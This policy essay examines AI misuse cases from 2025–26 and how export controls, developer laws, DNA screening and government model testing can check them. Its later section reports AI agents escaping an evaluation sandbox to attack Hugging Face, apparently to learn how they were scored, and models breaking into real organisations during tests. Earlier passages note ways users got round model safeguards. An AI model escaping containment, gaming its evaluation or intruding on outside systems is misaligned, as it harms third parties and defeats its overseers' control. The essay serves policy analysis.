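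A lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked 42 targets linked to European politics and broke into at least 14. He ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys. He also built a database of tens of millions of stolen records so that people could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Claude helped him develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and he used it to break into at least four websites. Anthropic says that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators.

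Fraud needs less technical skill and reaches more people. A Chinese company used Claude to run over 20 dating apps that it advertised as having only human users. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The company paid real people to handle video calls, which made the other profiles more believable. Claude almost never refused, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and nothing in it revealed the fraud.

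Most of the evidence for these cases comes from Anthropic's records, and the company usually doesn't name the victims. It did publish technical indicators for many of the 2026 cyber cases, which addresses part of the criticism of its GTG-1002 account.

Google identified what it believes was the first zero-day exploit developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular system administration tool. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. It had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model, and it doesn't believe they used Gemini.

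That is strong evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google has high confidence that a model did both, partly because the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic of a kind that AI models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the attack might have failed anyway, because the criminals had made errors that probably hindered it.

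### Terrorists

The evidence on terrorists is thinner and mostly concerns propaganda. Europol, the EU's police agency, and the UN experts who monitor Islamic State and al-Qaeda have reported that extremists use AI to produce propaganda. This saves them time and helps them reach people in other languages, but it doesn't give them weapons.

Police have found that a few attackers used AI in their planning. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Federal investigators reported similar AI use by the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May. The FBI treated the Palm Springs bombing as terrorism and the Las Vegas explosion mainly as a suicide. In both cases, investigators discovered the AI use after the explosion. Neither case shows that AI made the attacker more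 capable, because a determined person could find information on conventional explosives long before chatbots existed. The former Boko Haram members who described using AI to make bombs deadlier gave more direct testimony, but it is hard to check what difference the AI made.

The most advanced weapons work by what may be a non-state group comes from northern Yemen, where Anthropic found a cell using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one reviewing it and one doing research. One of its designs was a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Claude refused many requests, but the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell was asking Claude why.

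Anthropic does not say who employed these engineers. The Houthi movement, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controls most of northern Yemen and already has missiles. If the engineers worked for the Houthis, their case is a poor example of AI turning amateurs into missile builders, and Anthropic says the weapons developers it caught already had expertise and hardware. The weapons were conventional, and as far as is publicly known, no terrorist group has used AI to make a working biological or chemical weapon.

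### Biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of how hard biological and chemical weapons were to make before AI. The cult was rich, had its own laboratories and recruited trained scientists, but nobody is known to have died when it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s. The anthrax was a nearly harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult had more success with sarin, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and to attack the Tokyo subway the following March.

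The police had evidence pointing to sarin near Aum's compound months before the subway attack and were preparing a large raid, but they carried it out two days after the attack. So the cult's own technical failures probably protected Tokyo from its biological attacks, since neither the law nor the police did. If AI can now supply the skill the cult lacked, that protection is weaker.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet-only group.

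In an analysis they had not planned before seeing the results, the researchers also estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The estimate's interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit.

This trial is some evidence against the claim that any novice with a chatbot could already make a virus in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a worrying amount of help from AI. So few people finished in either group that, even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would more often than not have missed it. The participants were also novices with limited time, so we can learn little from them about how much AI would help a trained biologist with a year to spare.

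The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. A better model doesn't necessarily improve someone's laboratory skills, so the gap between reading about an experiment and doing it may persist. By October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial of that year's models.

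In September 2026, Anthropic published five biology cases, all involving experts. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. In one case, its safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later changed the service to send sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models.

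In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards limited him to its weakest models, and the company judges that most of the help was clerical. A third user used a much newer model to draft a complete grant application on relatives of smallpox in about an hour. The safeguards allowed this because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

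In a wider search covering 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts connected to the institutions of adversary states, and most were ordinary civilian science. An AI company can see what a scientist asks but usually can't tell whether a nearby laboratory is making vaccines or weapons. An intelligence agency sometimes can, so these cases are a stronger argument for giving such agencies a role than the hacking cases are.

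### Who caught them

| Case | Who found it | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | AI company, from its own monitoring | Little; no technical indicators published |
| Russian hotel Wi-Fi campaign | Microsoft and Anthropic | ReliaQuest reported part of it |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Investigative project | Anthropic confirmed it from account records |
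| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | AI company | Indicators published; the role of AI rests on Anthropic's account |
| Zero-day exploit | Google's security researchers | The flaw was real and the maker fixed it; the role of AI is inferred from the code |
| Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings | Police and federal investigators, afterwards | Records of the attackers' AI use |
| Yemeni missile software | AI company | Rests on Anthropic's account |
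| Virus research at a military institute | AI company, after an automatic block | Rests on Anthropic's account |

The public record therefore covers state hackers and criminals well and terrorists patchily. It contains no case of the person many governments fear most, a novice who makes a biological weapon with AI's help. Private companies made most of the discoveries in the table, and no intelligence agency appears in it. Intelligence agencies may still have found cases, since they seldom publish what they find, and they may have given companies undisclosed tips. But the table weakens the claim that only a security agency can find a determined actor. In several of these cases, a company closed the accounts of people whom no court could easily reach.

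Closing a Claude account doesn't always end the user's project. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude, and the Malian surveillance system runs on models inside the country. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to plan attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan, was also running his own model on an internal network. Anthropic found these people only because they also used Claude.

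## What rules on suppliers reach, and where they run out

No AI company can monitor a military researcher who runs a model on his own network, but he first needed chips and a model that somebody had trained. Supplier rules apply earlier, to the companies that make chips, train models, sell access to them or manufacture materials such as synthetic DNA.

### Chips and computing services

US export law binds companies that sell advanced AI chips abroad. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send the most capable chips to China, and the bureau's policy was to refuse nearly all applications. In January 2026 it began judging applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. It kept the stricter policy for more powerful chips. The department can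 also apply export controls to a finished model, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

A buyer who can't get a licence can use a shell company or smuggle the chips through a third country. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. A Chinese company can also avoid importing chips by renting them in a data centre outside China. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

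These controls most affect anyone who needs thousands of chips, usually a state or a large company training its own model. They do little to stop a terrorist who downloads a finished model. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

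### The companies that train models

The EU AI Act has the heaviest penalties of the laws that bind developers directly. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

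California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came first, and the other two states drew on it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their definitions. Both put the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Of the three states, only Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

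| | EU AI Act | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory annual audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
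| Start | Enforceable since August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. It would pay at most $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois, probably less than it would lose by delaying a profitable model for a day. New York's reporting deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

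Neither New York nor Illinois can block a model's release on the grounds that it is too dangerous. The developer sets its own danger thresholds, and officials can penalise it for breaking its framework but not for writing a lax one. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert help with a biological or chemical weapon can qualify no matter who directs the model, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so even a far more destructive version might fall outside that part of the definition.

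The training thresholds may also miss important models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a little over half the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of the American one. Epoch's much more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, also below the American threshold. Later models may have used much more computing power, and the Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will tend to miss more dangerous models over time.

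### Access to a finished model

OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The New York and Illinois laws require developers to publish any general restrictions on a model's use but don't prescribe them, so each company decides how carefully to check its customers.

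Attackers get round these checks by lying about who they are, stealing a real customer's API key or using a reseller that hides their identity. All three methods appear in the cases that Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026. Access rules are still useful when attackers get past them, because the company can close the account, and each new account takes time to get and gives the company another chance to notice the attacker.

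An attacker can avoid the checks entirely by switching to an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (British AISI, July 2026) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions from its compiled code, and the testers then asked again.

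An attacker who switches from Anthropic's Claude to GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro gives up capability but may save money. An attempt at a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Synthetic DNA

A novice can use an AI model to get instructions for making a virus, but still has to obtain the genetic material to build one from scratch. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to place it. Many large companies do this voluntarily.

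In the United States, the federal government has tried to extend the screening of DNA orders through its research grants. A framework that the Biden administration issued in 2024 required scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. As of early 2026, no federal law required every DNA company to screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that year that would require the companies themselves to screen. This would be an improvement, because a rule tied to grants doesn't cover a terrorist who pays with his own money.

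Screening can fail even at companies that do it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus in an FBI-approved exercise. A buyer can also go to a company that doesn't screen, or make DNA with a machine in their own laboratory. A law could require the makers of those machines to build in screening, but it wouldn't affect machines already sold without it.

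DNA screening still has an advantage over rules on AI models, because it works regardless of where the attacker got his instructions. He may have used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, but he still has to order the DNA. Governments worried about AI and biology could therefore do a lot of good without regulating AI.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Since none of these controls stops every attacker, it matters how soon an attacker can get an equivalent model that lacks them. To estimate this lag, researchers take a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and measure the time between the two releases.

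| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, May 2026 | Average of the leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated attack on a company network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

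Epoch's May figure covers general ability, such as mathematics and programming, and is weak evidence about hacking. AISI's figures cover only cyber operations, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about anything else, so we can't use them to estimate the lag for biological weapons. AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed. Epoch's October figure doesn't show that it has widened again, because Epoch uses a different index.

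AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but this understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed in the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not among the best cyber models even then. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so good performance there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

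Other evidence suggests that the true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure of four months, the real gap would be closer to eight. But the analysis also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

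The past lag between closed models and their open-weight equivalents may not hold for the next advance. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November, but AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat those advances. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not block the work. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

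### What the delay is worth

When a company restricts a dangerous model, it usually delays attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. The benefit depends on what defenders achieve in the meantime.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws that it fixed in Firefox 148. Anthropic then gave it early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 more. When GLM-5.2, which roughly matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, came out in June 2026, attackers could use it to look for flaws in Firefox, but a stronger model had already checked the code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a wider spike in reported software flaws after Mythos Preview appeared, which suggests that other defenders also used the time to look for flaws, though some of those reported may not have been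 fixed.

Mozilla can send an update to its users automatically, while a hospital may have to shut down a scanner to repair it. Suppose defenders find every flaw on the first day, and it takes them h months to fix half of the vulnerable machines, another h months to fix half of the rest, and so on. After a delay of L months, the share still vulnerable is

2^(−L/h)

If h is one month, a four-month delay leaves 6% of machines vulnerable and a seven-month delay leaves less than 1%. If h is a year, the same delays leave 79% and 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a few months could be very valuable for browsers and of little use to a power company with old equipment. Governments could make the same delay more valuable by paying for faster repairs.

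Fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish some fixes in its open source code before the update reaches users, and a fix shows a careful reader where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and that the victim would only have had to click once. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less if a cheap model can work out the flaw from the fix.

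Delay works differently in biology than in cyber operations. Cyber attackers and defenders compete continually, so defenders who always get new models a few months earlier may keep their advantage even though every restriction eventually fails. In biology, a model good enough to help somebody make a pathogen will still be good enough years later, whatever better models exist by then. A few months' delay would be worth having if governments used it to require DNA screening or stockpile protective equipment, but worth much less if they just waited.

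Restricting models also puts defenders without early access at a disadvantage. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. I think the Firefox figures support giving defenders early access rather than releasing models to everybody immediately, provided that small organisations can get it as well as large software companies.

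### Stolen models and foreign developers

A thief who copies a closed model's parameters can use the frontier model immediately, without the developer's monitoring. If he publishes the files, everyone else can too.

The New York and Illinois laws require a large developer's framework to describe how the company protects unreleased parameters. But theft is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or falls under another part of the definition. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and kept it for later use, the developer might have no duty under these provisions to tell either state. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice undertake to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of parameters, within five days of learning about it. Such early reports are useful because defenders could start preparing before anyone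 used the stolen model.

Foreign developers are a harder problem, because they can release a comparable model without stealing anything. New York's law applies to any model that operates even partly in the state, so it could cover a Chinese company that offered its service there and passed the size thresholds, but collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult. The EU could order the company to recall an open-weight model, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open-weight models.

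Foreign companies can still choose to be careful. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, published the model's scores on two cyber tests and held back its parameters for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. That is much shorter than the months Mozilla had. No American official could have forced Z.ai to wait longer, but the Chinese government could have, which is a good reason to negotiate with it.

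### Which limits a security agency could overcome

Security agencies can help most where a supplier rule fails because the people applying it don't know what the attacker is doing. Customs officers may see only a routine shipment of servers to Malaysia, while an intelligence agency may know that the buyer works for the Chinese military. An agency could also warn an AI company that foreign spies have recruited one of its employees, or tell a DNA company that a customer's laboratory doesn't exist. Companies can't easily get this information themselves.

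An agency might also learn that a foreign developer is about to release a dangerous model. That would give defenders more time, even if the agency couldn't prevent the release. The agency could try to sabotage the developer, but that would risk retaliation, and the developer might well have backups.

A security agency can't use secret intelligence to retrieve an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Secret intelligence also doesn't give the NSA or GCHQ legal authority over a company in Beijing. Giving a security agency the final decision about releases would not solve either problem.

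The security agencies' help here also depends on supplier rules. A tip about a smuggler is much more useful if the sale he plans is illegal, and a warning about a customer ordering DNA helps only if the company is willing or required to refuse him.

### When the source is a law-abiding company

Identifiable companies' own models caused several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, so the argument that regulation can't bind determined actors doesn't apply to those incidents.

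The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had left the environment meant to contain them during a cyber evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. An intelligence agency would have had no plot to uncover, but an inspector might have prevented the attack by checking whether the test environment was isolated.

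Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, and an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal. Regulators could require AI developers to isolate their tests, limit what agents can reach on the internet and tell victims promptly. Developers could comply without anyone first having to catch a criminal, and a regulator could fine them if they didn't.

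These incidents show that a policy designed only around terrorists would miss a large part of the danger. They don't show that regulation would stop a terrorist or that existing law is adequate. The New York and Illinois laws require large developers to assess the risks of using models internally and to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months. But their definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that the break-ins at Hugging Face or the three organisations would meet that standard. A simpler duty to report any unauthorised entry into somebody else's network would cover them all.

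## How agencies test models before release

Before anyone can restrict a dangerous model, someone has to discover the danger, preferably while only the developer can use the model. Developers do most of the testing themselves. Governments run their own tests because developers have a commercial reason to hurry, and because officials may know things about attackers that developers don't. The second reason is the main argument for giving government testing to a security agency.

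### Why testers may need secrets

A typical cyber test gives a model a computer system to attack and records how far it gets. The test's designers must choose the system, its flaws and its defences. An intelligence agency may know which attack methods currently work for foreign hackers, so testers can check whether a model makes those methods easier to use. It may also know which security products the hackers routinely get past, and a model that defeats only those products isn't very alarming. If the agency learns that a foreign army has spent years trying to break into port control systems, testers should worry more about a model's skill at attacking those systems than at attacking online shops.

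An agency may even know of flaws that nobody else has found. Suppose it has discovered a hole in a popular router and hasn't told the manufacturer. Testers can ask a model to examine the router's software, and if the model finds the hole, it can't have copied the answer from the internet. This would be an unusually clean test of whether a model can discover flaws, but publishing it would hand the hole to every attacker. (The agency could also have told the manufacturer, which would have protected everyone who owns the router.)

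A published test can inform attackers even if it contains no undisclosed flaws. It could show them which exploits defenders can detect, a reason for secrecy that Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* discusses. The choice of tasks also reveals which attacks officials fear most. A developer who knows the tasks could train a model to fail them and so avoid extra scrutiny, while leaving it just as useful to an attacker.

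Most reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks rather than the results. Testers can announce that a model succeeded in six of ten attempts without explaining how. They can also keep tasks private without classifying them, as universities do with exam papers. Classification limits the material to people with security clearances and exposes leakers to prosecution. It is necessary only when the test contains something the state has to protect, such as an undisclosed flaw or a clue to how it watches foreign hackers.

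### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump planned to sign the order in late May 2026 but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised objections with him in person, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early draft would have made testing compulsory, and that the draft Trump declined to sign gave the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June makes participation voluntary and gives the government 30 days.

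Section 3 of the order, which the White House posted on its website, gave officials 60 days to set up the testing arrangements:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. They consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.
2. The Director of the NSA decides what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials.
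3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A final clause rules out reading the section as authority for a compulsory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model.

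The second step is ambiguous. The section calls for a threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA. The Director's job could be to choose the threshold, apply it to particular models, or both. The Federation of American Scientists interprets the section to mean both.

In the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as running up to its public release. A developer that followed the whole procedure would therefore show a model first to the government, then to selected companies and finally to everyone else. A bank or a power company could use the middle stage to find and repair its own flaws. The order sets no minimum length for that stage or for the government's, so a developer could offer the government a week.

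The order also does not specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds. Nothing in section 3 lets officials delay a release or make a developer fix a problem. But the clause against licensing restricts only that section, and officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. Later in June, for example, the Commerce Department used export control law against two Anthropic models.

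Developers can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA can still assess it. In remarks carried by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, complained that the NSA attaches the label through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order's text supports him, since officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". In practice, though, the NSA will find it hard to assess a model without the developer's help until the public can use it. The label creates no legal duty under the order, although officials might use it to justify action under another law.

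Taking part carries some risk for the developer. The order requires safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against dishonest insiders. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also notes that Trump provided no new money, so the agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets.

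### What has happened since August 2026

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of the next day's briefing. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations the government was already running.

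More than ten companies attended the briefing, including Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that officials disclosed the details only to the companies that attended, and that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle them. A developer that wasn't invited would have to decide whether to join the programme without having read its terms.

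The companies also did not know whom to deal with. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary each led part of the work, and the White House had put nobody in overall charge of contact with developers, according to CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies*. Clayton's appointment in October may have helped, since Trump gave him the job of coordinating.

Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now. This exemption is strange, because testing before release is most valuable for models that nobody can recall afterwards. The administration has a reason to exempt open models, because it wants other countries to adopt American ones, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. Including open-weight models would also have done little about the Chinese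 ones that British and American testers have been most concerned with, because a voluntary American programme gives Chinese developers no obvious reason to submit their models.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He described many conversations with frontier developers but didn't name them or confirm that any had given the agency an unreleased model. As Defense One points out, "access" could mean testing a model or using one. The NSA had reportedly been trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos to check the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants models for its own operations would want access to all of them even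 if it had no testing duties, so Kosiba's remark is weak evidence that the testing programme was working.

There are other signs that developers share alarming results with the agency. In December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use, as reported in the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The NSA was a sensible place to bring them because it has unusual expertise in making and breaking codes. However, the companies could have disclosed them without any programme for testing models.

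The choice of trusted partners has confused people outside the government, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. Early access is valuable to a business, and officials have published no criteria for getting it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use the selection against companies it is in conflict with, in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a water company, for example, could see whether it qualifies.

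It is also doubtful how voluntary the programme is. In late June, before the framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to 高, government officials then had to approve each customer individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. OpenAI's agreement is consistent with that, especially as the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

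### CAISI and UK AISI

American civilian officials were testing models well before Trump gave the NSA its role. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, bringing the number of companies with agreements to five. CAISI announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

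Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have the safeguards weakened or removed. If testers used only the ordinary version and it refused a request, they would learn little about what the model could do for someone with a good jailbreak or a stolen copy. Testing both versions lets them measure the underlying danger and the strength of the safeguards separately.

CAISI can also use classified information. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, and officials from across the government can take part. They give regular feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that CAISI convenes. In principle, an NSA specialist can therefore bring a classified task to a civilian tester who already has the model, but how often this happens is not public.

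CAISI's difficulties are mainly political and financial. Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May 2026 over who should evaluate models, and draft plans suggested that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). CNA reported in October that CAISI still has a part in the new framework, but a White House official complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings, which Senator Ted Budd had asked the White House about in June in *CAISI Letter* (2026).

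UK AISI still publishes its results while working with Britain's security agencies, so a tester can evidently do both. Its best-known result comes from a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10.

The results show that these models can sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish, at least when nobody is defending the network. They are weaker evidence that the newer version is better, because if the two were equally good and shared nine successes, the newer one would get at least six of them by chance about 18% of the time.

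The difference may also matter less than it appears to. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. With five attempts, the older version's 30% becomes 83% and the newer version's 60% becomes 99%. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert somebody, which would make the later ones harder.

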